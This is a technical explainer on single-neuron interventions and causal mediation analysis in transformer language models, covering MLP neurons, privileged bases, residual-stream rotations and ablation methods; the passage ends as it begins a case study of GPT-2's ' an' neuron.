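# Single-neuron interventions and causal mediation analysis in language models

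## What a neuron is and what it means to intervene on one

In a single-neuron intervention, a researcher sets one neuron, or hidden unit, of a language model to a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how the output changes. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method older than language models, estimates how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. In a language model, the cause is a change in the input text, the outcome is the model's prediction, and the intermediate variable is a neuron or group of neurons. Both methods belong to interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers have used them to investigate where a model encodes a gender stereotype or the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

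### The transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector whose length is called the model's width. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, or layers. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, also called a feed-forward network), which processes each position separately.

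Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it to what is already there, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer $i$ is

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output, $m^{(i)}$ is the MLP output, and $r^{(0)}$ is the vector for the token itself. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, which yields a raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and it converts those scores into probabilities for the next token. So an MLP can affect the prediction only through what it adds to this sum, either directly or because a later layer picks the addition up.

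### Neurons inside the MLP

Let $x$ be the residual stream at one position, after a normalisation step that rescales it. The MLP multiplies $x$ by a matrix (the up-projection) to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry of that vector, and multiplies the result by a second matrix (the down-projection) to return to the model's width:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\phi(W_{\text{up}}\,x).$$

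The longer vector in the middle, $h = \phi(W_{\text{up}}x)$, is the hidden layer. An MLP neuron is one entry of $h$, a single number taken after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Because $\phi$ acts on each entry separately, the architecture makes these entries a preferred coordinate system, called a privileged basis.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector. The same MLP is therefore a sum over neurons:

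$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_k h_k\,w_k, \qquad h_k = \phi(u_k \cdot x).$$

Here $u_k$ is the $k$-th row of the up-projection and determines which inputs activate the neuron. The $k$-th column of the down-projection, $w_k$, is the neuron's write vector. Both are fixed after training, and only the activation $h_k$ varies between inputs. A neuron can therefore only add a multiple of $w_k$ to the residual stream. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) describes this arrangement as a memory, with the rows $u_k$ as keys and the write vectors as values.

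A neuron's write vector can suggest what the neuron does. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) compares the write vector of every neuron in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with a direction in the residual stream that tracks positive and negative sentiment. A few neurons align with that direction far more closely than the rest. One of them, in layer 6, activates on phrases such as "however" or "on the other hand" when they follow something negative.

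Language models have many layers, each with thousands of hidden neurons. BERT-base, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanked-out words, has a width of 768. Each of its 12 layers has 3,072 hidden neurons, for a total of 36,864. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 239,616 neurons, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Every neuron takes a separate value at each token position, so a twenty-token prompt produces over nine million activations in Llama 3.1 8B. An experimenter therefore has to specify both which neuron to change and at which token positions.

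### Gated neurons and the sign of an activation

BERT's MLP has the plain form given above. Most recent models use a gated form, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several versions. The commonest, SwiGLU, computes the hidden layer from two projections of the same input:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

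The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU (also called "Swish") is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to $z$ for strongly positive ones. The down-projection and the write vectors work as before. The gated layer needs three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to keep the parameter count the same. The gated networks still predicted held-out text better than the plain ones. He had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU, while Gemma uses a close relative with a different gate function.

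The gate changes what a neuron's activation means for an intervention. In a plain MLP, the nonlinearity is zero or only slightly negative on one side, so a neuron is either roughly off or on to some degree. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe the cases in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. When the gate input is strongly positive, the neuron adds its write vector if the linear input is strongly positive and subtracts it if the linear input is strongly negative. When the gate input is slightly below zero, SiLU is slightly negative too, which has a smaller effect and gives the activation the opposite sign to the linear input.

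They illustrate this with a hypothetical neuron whose gate detects when a verb should come next and whose linear input detects evidence for or against the word "review". The neuron's activation stays near zero unless a verb is due, in which case the neuron can make "review" more or less likely, depending on the evidence. The activation's sign has no meaning by itself, because negating both the linear input weights and the write vector leaves the neuron's effect unchanged.

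In practice, neurons take both positive and negative values, and the two signs don't always correspond to related things. In their work on Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues label the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately. One neuron in layer 30 is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. For such a neuron, zero is a midpoint, and doubling a negative activation makes the neuron subtract more of its output vector.

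### Observing a neuron and setting it

The simplest way to study a neuron is to run the model on a lot of text and note when its activation is high. Suppose that the model tends to produce some output $y$ on those occasions. The researcher has then learned something about $P(y \mid h_k = c)$, the probability of $y$ among inputs on which the neuron happens to have the value $c$. An intervention concerns a different quantity,

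$$P(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(h_k = c)),$$

the probability of $y$ on a given input $x$ when someone has forced the neuron to $c$. The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, and it marks the difference between finding a variable at a value and putting it there.

In practice the researcher runs the model on $x$ as far as the neuron's layer, replaces $h_k$ with $c$ at one or more token positions, and lets all later computation proceed normally. Everything earlier stays as it was. At each of those positions the residual stream shifts at once by

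$$(c - h_k)\,w_k,$$

and whatever then happens to the output happens because of that shift. Arora and colleagues, for instance, write $M(x;\ \mathrm{do}(v = \alpha v(x)))$ for the output of model $M$ when they multiply a neuron's own activation by a factor $\alpha$. Not everyone uses the notation. Dai and colleagues write an ordinary conditional probability, but they define the value in it as a constant that they assign to the neuron, which makes it an intervention all the same.

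The two quantities differ because the texts that activate a neuron differ from other texts in many ways, and most of those differences affect the output through paths that don't include the neuron. A neuron that fires on the word "Ireland" will fire shortly before the model answers "Dublin" even if its write vector doesn't affect the answer. In medicine or economics, distinguishing causation from correlation requires a randomised trial or strong assumptions. It is easier in a language model because the experimenter can run the same input twice and change only the neuron's activation.

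Dai and colleagues found that a neuron's activation can be a poor guide to its effect on a model's output. For each of many facts, they selected about four neurons in BERT-base by high activation and about four by an attribution score, which uses gradients to estimate how much a neuron affects the probability of the right answer. Setting the high-activation neurons to zero lowered that probability by 1.47% on average, compared with 29.03% for the high-attribution neurons. The comparison somewhat favors the attribution score, which estimates roughly what the test measures. But the high-activation neurons had little effect because they were active nearly everywhere and had little to do with the fact. Their activation averaged 2.47 on sentences likely to state the fact and 2.24 on sentences chosen at random.

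### Why correlation was found wanting

The best-known early case of a meaningful neuron in a language model comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that transformers later displaced, to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on this "sentiment neuron" alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They also intervened on the unit by fixing it at +1 or −1 during text generation. The network generated correspondingly positive or negative reviews, though some of the negative ones still contained cheerful sentences. This is good evidence that the unit can steer the output. The classification results do not support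 their further inference that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained, because other units could carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by removing the unit from the classifier's inputs and retraining the classifier. Accuracy went from 91.76% to 91.87% on one set of film reviews and from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB. Classifiers given 100 randomly chosen units usually beat the sentiment neuron alone. These results show that the information was spread widely. They do not show how the language model's own predictions would have changed without the unit, since it was removed only from the classifier's inputs and stayed active in the network.

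In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) intervened on units in running networks, though the networks were image classifiers. They gave each unit a selectivity score, $(\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}})/(\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}})$, where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class of images that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. A score of 0 means the same average response to every class, and 1 means a response to one class only. They then clamped units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's performance fell. If selective units were more important, higher selectivity should go with a larger fall. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, which is close to zero. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small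 photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. This effect came mostly from the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others. Having an obvious interpretation therefore did not make a unit more likely to be important. Morcos and colleagues tested only selectivity for whole classes, and said that finer features might behave differently.

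Removing one unit at a time has its own weakness, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. When several units carry the same information, removing any one of them barely affects the network's performance, so each looks unnecessary. One group that repeated the single-unit result also removed many units together, and in that test selectivity appeared to help. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that such a test disables a neuron in a network that learned with it present, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units. A small effect from a single-neuron intervention is therefore weaker evidence than a large one.

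The neuron may also be the wrong thing to intervene on, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity.

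## Choosing the unit: MLP hidden neurons and directions in the residual stream

In papers on language models, "neuron" can mean an entry of the MLP's hidden layer (as in the formulas above), a coordinate of the MLP's output, or a coordinate of the residual stream. The last column of the table below gives the number of each at one layer and token position of Llama 3.1 8B.

| What a paper may call a neuron | Where it sits | Vector length | Llama 3.1 8B |
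|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation, $h_k$ | After the nonlinearity, before the down-projection | Hidden size | 14,336 |
| Coordinate of the MLP output, $m_j$ | After the down-projection, before the addition | Model width | 4,096 |
| Coordinate of the residual stream, $r_j$ | In the running sum | Model width | 4,096 |

Arora and colleagues use hidden activations. They note that earlier work on circuits (small sets of components that together produce a behaviour) treated MLP outputs as neurons, and that circuits of hidden activations are about 100 times smaller. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses "neuron basis" for the residual stream, and Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, also call the coordinates of a word's layer representation neurons. As before, this report uses "neuron"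 only for a hidden activation, and "coordinate" for a component of an MLP output or of the residual stream.

### Rotating the residual stream

An orthogonal matrix $Q$, one with $Q^\top Q = I$, rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that one can multiply a transformer's residual stream by such a matrix and adjust the weights so that the model computes exactly the same function. The construction has five steps.

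1. Multiply every token's starting vector by $Q$, so that the stream begins as $Qr^{(0)}$.
2. Leave the normalisation alone. It divides a vector by a measure of its length, which $Q$ doesn't change, so it now returns $Qx$ where it used to return $x$.
3. Replace each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $WQ^\top$. In the MLP, $W_{\text{up}}Q^\top Qx = W_{\text{up}}x$, so every neuron keeps its old activation.
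4. Replace each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream by $QW$. The MLP's output changes from $m$ to $Qm$, and since $Qr + Qm = Q(r+m)$, the stream after the addition is the old stream, rotated.
5. Replace the final matrix $U$, which produces the logits, by $UQ^\top$. Then $UQ^\top Qr = Ur$, and the predictions are the same as before.

Attention's query, key and value matrices likewise read from the stream, and its output matrix writes to it. Because all blocks add to one sum, the blocks, the embeddings and the final matrix must all share one $Q$. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses this coupling across layers.

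Step 2 holds only if the normalisation treats all directions alike. RMSNorm, which Llama models use, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. These scales treat coordinates differently, but one can multiply them into the next matrix beforehand. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out one direction, because it removes the component along the all-ones vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the preceding write matrices and the scales into the following read matrices. This gives an RMSNorm model with the same outputs, which they can then rotate.

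Each trained model is thus one of infinitely many that behave identically and differ only in their residual coordinates. Coordinate 17 in one model is a mixture of all the coordinates in another. The architecture gives no individual coordinate a meaning of its own, so the residual stream has no privileged basis. The same is true of the MLP output, which rotates with the stream in step 4.

The MLP's hidden layer has a privileged basis because its nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. Rotating the layer without changing the function the model computes would require $\phi(Qz) = Q\phi(z)$, which fails even in two dimensions. Suppose $\phi$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, $z = (1, -1)$, and $Q$ rotates vectors by 45 degrees. Applying ReLU first gives $(1, 0)$, which $Q$ turns into $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results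 differ, so a rotated hidden layer computes a different function.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, classify the weight changes that each part of a transformer allows without changing its function. Hidden neurons with a smooth nonlinearity such as GELU can only swap places. With ReLU, one can also split a neuron into two that share its activation. In a gated MLP, one can multiply a neuron's linear input weights by any nonzero number and divide its write vector by the same number. This rescaling keeps the neuron the same, but it means that the size of an activation means little without the length of the write vector. They used these symmetries to align separately trained GPT-2 models, with one orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream and one reordering of neurons per MLP. They could then interpolate linearly between the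 two models' weights with little or no loss in performance, which earlier attempts that only reordered neurons had often failed to do.

Engineers use the same asymmetry to compress models. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated the residual stream of Llama 2 models to remove extreme values, which make activations hard to store in four bits. They built that rotation into the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. For the hidden layer, they had to insert an operation after the nonlinearity and undo it in the down-projection.

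A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Polysemantic neurons show that many features don't align this way.

### Residual coordinates in trained models

The rotation argument covers what the architecture can compute, but not which of the equivalent models training will find. In practice, training favours some coordinates over others. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers certain residual coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, a large feature would spread over all the coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried to explain why this doesn't happen.

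They trained a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280, and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever went above 6 on a test batch. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers, or about 2 to 5% of its coordinates. They also wanted a measure without a threshold and chose kurtosis,

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(r_j-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the coordinates of a single activation vector. A vector pointing in a random direction has coordinates that look like draws from a normal distribution, for which the kurtosis is 3. The trained model's residual stream had a kurtosis far above that. When they applied a random rotation to the same vectors, it fell to almost exactly 3.

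Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. LayerNorm depends on the choice of coordinates, so they trained a model with a form of RMSNorm that doesn't. The tails were at least as heavy as before. Floating-point rounding was another possible cause, because it might make it useful to keep large and small quantities in separate coordinates. To test this, they rotated the weights of the RMSNorm model after training, and its loss barely changed. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. These models performed as well as the baseline and had a residual kurtosis of about 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for computation. With a different rotation for every read and write, only small tails remained. The model evidently doesn't need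 special coordinates, and the heavy tails seem to build up when all the layers work in the same coordinates.

The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam scales each parameter's update using a running average of that parameter's squared gradient. Squaring a vector entry by entry does not commute with rotation, so rotating the parameters changes the path Adam takes through training, whereas plain gradient descent takes the same path, rotated. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely cause but said they had not proved it.

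In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which is very direct evidence of the optimizer's effect in a model of this size. Training with Adam took about one sixteenth as many steps to reach the same loss, which explains why nobody repeats this comparison on a large model.

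Later work mostly agrees, though less directly. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started transformers from weights that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, which has no effect on what the head computes. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56%. This result concerns the space inside a head rather than the residual stream, but the mechanism is the same. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis with Muon, an optimiser whose behaviour doesn't change when the basis is rotated, than with Adam on four benchmarks, and slightly higher kurtosis on another. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a model with 290 million parameters in which the same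 coordinate was the largest outlier in 92% of layers. The outlier remained when the model had a separate, protected channel for its predictions, which is what one would expect if the optimiser causes it. *S2D* (2026), a paper on compression, concludes from earlier work of this kind that the extreme values are mostly by-products of optimisation and that models can work without them.

So residual coordinates are not quite arbitrary in trained models, but this is weak evidence for treating them as units of meaning. High kurtosis shows that some coordinates are unusually large, not that any of them stands for a concept, and most coordinates aren't outliers. Outliers also complicate ablation, because setting one to zero unintentionally changes the other coordinates at the next normalisation step. Suppose 1,279 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 20. Setting the large one to zero shortens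 the vector, so normalisation makes every other coordinate about 15% larger than it would have been.

### A neuron intervention is a push along a fixed direction

Raising neuron $k$ by $\delta$ at one token position adds $\delta w_k$ to the residual stream there. Later layers receive only the stream, so adding $\delta w_k$ directly to it instead gives exactly the same output. (Gemma 2 models are an exception because they normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream.) An experimenter who changes the neuron can choose the size and sign of the change to the stream but not its direction, which is always along $w_k$.

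The reverse doesn't hold: a given direction in the stream seldom belongs to a single neuron. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1. The amount of $v$ in the stream after layer $i$ is

$$v \cdot r^{(i)} = v \cdot r^{(0)} + \sum_{l \le i} v \cdot a^{(l)} + \sum_{l \le i}\sum_k h^{(l)}_k\,\bigl(v \cdot w^{(l)}_k\bigr).$$

The first term comes from the token itself, the second from attention heads and the third from neurons. After 16 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the third term includes 229,376 neurons. Most contribute little, but few write vectors are exactly perpendicular to $v$. Even the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, with which a few neurons align closely, receives contributions from more than one neuron. Setting the amount of $v$ to a value $c$ replaces $r$ with $r + (c - v\cdot r)\,v$, which overrides all these contributions at once.

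A toy MLP makes the difference concrete. It has a stream of width 2, two ReLU neurons and no normalisation. The stream arrives as $x = (2, 1)$. Neuron 1 reads along $u_1 = (1, 1)$ and writes along $w_1 = (1, 2)$. Neuron 2 reads along $u_2 = (1, -1)$ and writes along $w_2 = (1, -1)$. Their activations are

$$h_1 = 2 + 1 = 3, \qquad h_2 = 2 - 1 = 1,$$

and the MLP's output is $3\,(1,2) + 1\,(1,-1) = (4, 5)$. Now make an equivalent copy of the model by rotating everything with

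$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Original | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the MLP | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Hidden activations | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Write vector of neuron 1 | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Write vector of neuron 2 | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| MLP output | (4, 5) | (−1.6, 6.2) |
| Stream after the MLP | (6, 6) | (−1.2, 8.4) |

Setting neuron 1 to zero subtracts $3w_1$ from the stream, which changes it by $(-3, -6)$ in the original and $(3, -6)$ in the copy. $Q$ maps the first change to the second, so the two models still make all the same predictions.

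Setting the first coordinate of the MLP output to zero, however, has different effects in the two models. In the original, it changes the residual stream by $(-4, 0)$. In the copy, it changes the stream by $(1.6, 0)$, which corresponds to $(0.96, -1.28)$ in the original's coordinates. Since the two models compute the same function, the result of this intervention depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

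Neither neuron could have produced the push of $(-4, 0)$ alone, because neuron 1 always moves the second coordinate twice as far as the first, and neuron 2 always moves the two coordinates equally far in opposite directions. To produce it together, they would need activations of $5/3$ and $-5/3$, but a ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative. An intervention on an output coordinate can therefore put the residual stream in a state that this MLP could never have caused on that input.

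### The same neuron at two token positions

A neuron has the same weights at every token position, and only its activation differs. Arora and colleagues still count one neuron at two positions as two nodes in the graph of computations that leads to the output.

One reason to do so is that a push at the last position can reach the logits directly through the running sum, while a push at an earlier position affects the next word only if an attention head in a later layer carries it forward. No attention comes after the MLP in the final layer, so changing a neuron there at an earlier position has no effect on the word that follows the prompt.

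In one task that Arora and colleagues study, different neurons matter at different positions in the prompt. The prompt is a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the model has to choose between "have" and "has". At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. At "cars", where the model must produce the verb, they are in very late layers and concern the number of the verb. Changing a neuron at all positions together would show that it matters somewhere in the sentence, but not which of these roles it has. Vig and colleagues avoid this problem by intervening only at the word that names a profession.

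### What each choice of unit can support

If changing a hidden neuron's activation has an effect, that is evidence that later layers respond, on that input and at that position, to how much of the direction $w_k$ the neuron adds to the residual stream. This claim is about an identifiable part of the model, and it still holds if the residual stream is rotated and the weights are adjusted to match. The effect doesn't show whether other neurons add the same direction, and if the change pushes the neuron far beyond its usual range, the effect is mostly evidence about the direction rather than the neuron.

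A claim about one coordinate of the MLP output is a claim about the combined output of thousands of neurons, measured along an axis that could have been chosen differently. The choice of unit can also change where a behaviour seems to be located. When Arora and colleagues scored units by their estimated effect on verb agreement, the top MLP output coordinates were overwhelmingly in the last two layers, while the top hidden neurons were spread much more evenly through the model.

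A single residual coordinate has the same arbitrary axis, and it also mixes in the outputs of the attention heads and all earlier layers. A direction that a researcher picks for a reason, such as one that tracks sentiment, is a better unit because it rotates with the stream, so rotating the model doesn't affect the result. Changing the activation along that direction can show that later layers use the information stored there. To find which components put the information there, the researcher has to examine the individual terms of the sum that makes up the stream.

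## Choosing the value: patching, ablating and scaling a neuron

After choosing a neuron and a token position, an experimenter must choose a replacement value for the neuron's activation. Replacing the activation $h_k$ with $c$ shifts the residual stream by $(c - h_k)\,w_k$, so the effect of $c$ depends on the activation it replaces. Suppose a neuron's activation is −0.1 on nine inputs out of ten and 5.9 on the tenth, so its mean is 0.5. The table shows how much each common replacement changes its activation.

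| Replacement value | Change when the neuron is at 5.9 | Change when it is at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −5.9 | +0.1 |
| Its mean over the dataset | −5.4 | +0.6 |
| Its value on a random input | usually −6.0, sometimes 0 | usually 0, sometimes +6.0 |
| Its value on a matched prompt that puts it in the other state | −6.0 | +6.0 |
| Twice its own value | +5.9 | −0.1 |

Researchers call the first three zero, mean and resample ablation. The fourth is activation patching with a counterfactual prompt, and the last is scaling. When the neuron is active, the first four mostly have similar effects. When it is at rest, their effects range from almost no change to a large one, so a result averaged over many inputs can depend heavily on which method the experimenter used.

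### Zero

Setting a neuron to zero removes its contribution to the residual stream, just as deleting it would. This is the right test for an engineer who wants to shrink the model. It is a worse test of what information the neuron carries because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the problem by splitting the output of an attention head into an average and a deviation from it. The same split works for a neuron:

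$$h_k(x) = \mu_k + \delta_k(x).$$

The deviation $\delta_k(x)$ is the part of the neuron's activation that is specific to this input. The mean $\mu_k$ adds the same vector, $\mu_k w_k$, to the residual stream on every input. Later layers were trained with that vector present and may depend on it. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both, so a drop in performance after zero ablation could come from the loss of either.

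BERT and GPT-2 use the GELU nonlinearity, which multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Its output is close to zero for very negative inputs, dips to about −0.17 near $z = -0.75$, and returns to zero at $z = 0$. A neuron whose input is usually around −0.75 therefore has a usual activation of about −0.17, and zeroing it raises that activation. The shift is small for one neuron, but zeroing a thousand neurons together can introduce a shift like this in each of them.

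In a gated neuron, an activation near zero can mean two things. Gerstner and Schütze's "review" neuron is near zero when no verb is due, but also when a verb is due and the evidence for and against the word balances. If the neuron is forced to zero, later layers can't distinguish these cases. When a neuron's positive and negative activations mark unrelated things, zero ablation removes both functions, and the experimenter has to separate the inputs by the sign of the activation to find out which mattered.

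How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation on tests of grammar. The drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often well away from zero. The high correlations in the first five are weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because the experiment replaced every unit's activation with one mean pooled over all units and layers. In those models, that mean was so close to zero that the two ablations were almost the same operation. The experiment didn't test replacing each unit's activation with its own mean.

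*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a fairer comparison, using attention heads. It ablates five heads that Llama 3.1 8B relies on for grade-school maths problems, and performance falls by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means. The difference is within the spread between repeated runs, so the choice between zero and the mean may not change the conclusion when a component matters this much.

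### The mean and a random input

Mean ablation measures what the model loses when a neuron stops responding to differences between inputs. The result depends on which inputs go into the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the chosen dataset and preserve whatever is constant. This can help isolate a narrow task. If every prompt is a grammatical English sentence, for example, the method leaves general grammar processing intact. But a neuron that does the same essential work on every prompt will appear to do nothing.

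The mean can also be a value that the neuron never takes. The invented neuron above, for example, has a mean of 0.5 but is only ever at −0.1 or 5.9. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the most common value instead, after observing that the activations of individual neurons often cluster around one peak. For the invented neuron, that value is −0.1, which can reasonably be treated as "off".

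Resample ablation takes the neuron's value from another input, so every replacement occurs in normal use. It measures how the model performs when the neuron's value comes from the wrong text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that resampling differs from mean ablation by more than noise. Mean ablation inserts the average activation once, whereas resampling inserts many activations and averages their effects, and the results differ because the rest of the model is nonlinear. A single random draw is therefore almost useless. For a neuron that is usually inactive, most draws switch it off and a few switch it on in the wrong place, and the average combines the harm from both.

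### A matched counterfactual prompt

The experimenter can instead choose the other prompt to differ from the first in one respect. Patching the neuron's value from one prompt into the other then tests whether the neuron carries that difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) says that such patches tend to keep the model closer to its normal activations than ablations do.

The patch can go in either direction. Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour the clean prompt and the altered version the corrupted prompt. Putting the corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the neuron's usual value, while putting the clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore it. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers, recommends zero ablation only when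 no contrasting pair of prompts is available.

Patching between two matched prompts does not detect neurons that respond only to what the prompts have in common. Suppose that a model must choose between "a" and "an", and one neuron signals to later layers that an article is due while another signals which article. Changing the next noun from "apple" to "lemon" changes only the second neuron's activation. The first neuron takes the same value on both prompts, so patching it has no effect, even if the model could not produce either article without it.

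Finding good pairs of texts is also difficult. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the two texts usually have to match token for token at all but a few positions, that each task needs a new way of altering the prompt, and that some behaviours may have no suitable pair. Because the two texts share most of their words, the patched value also depends on the original text and may still contain some of the information that the experimenter meant to remove.

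### The best constant

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They separate two ways in which a replacement value can harm performance. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The false value can make the model treat the input like a different one, or it can conflict with the rest of the residual stream, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training and making their outputs incoherent.

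To keep spoofing small, they choose the constant that does the least harm. For a neuron, this is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M(x;\ \mathrm{do}(h_k = a)),\ M(x)\bigr),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original model's predictions on the same input. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss. If $g(a)$ is the expected loss for the constant $a$, then zero and mean ablation each give $g$ at one point, and resampling gives an average of $g$ over many points. None of these can be below the minimum of $g$.

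The tests of optimal ablation used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. Since the optimal constant also contains no information about the individual prompt, most of the damage measured with the older methods came from the inserted value. The methods also ranked components differently, with rank correlations to counterfactual patching of 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

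These results concern whole heads and blocks, whose outputs are long vectors and so leave far more room for spoofing than a single neuron's activation. A fitted constant can also understate the harm of ablation. Although it is the same for every prompt, it is tuned to the task, so it can supply whatever is useful across all the prompts, as the mean can. Optimal ablation gives a lower bound on the harm from removing a neuron's information, so it is most useful when the measured harm is still large.

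The choice of value also affects which search methods appear to work well. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests several ways of ranking components, both by patching from a counterfactual input and by zeroing. Gradient-based methods that did well with patching did much worse with zeroing.

### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023), an early study of a single neuron, used patching to investigate how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an" before it has produced the noun. Miller and Neo couldn't find a prompt on which GPT-2 small predicted " an" (the leading space is part of the token), so they used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters.

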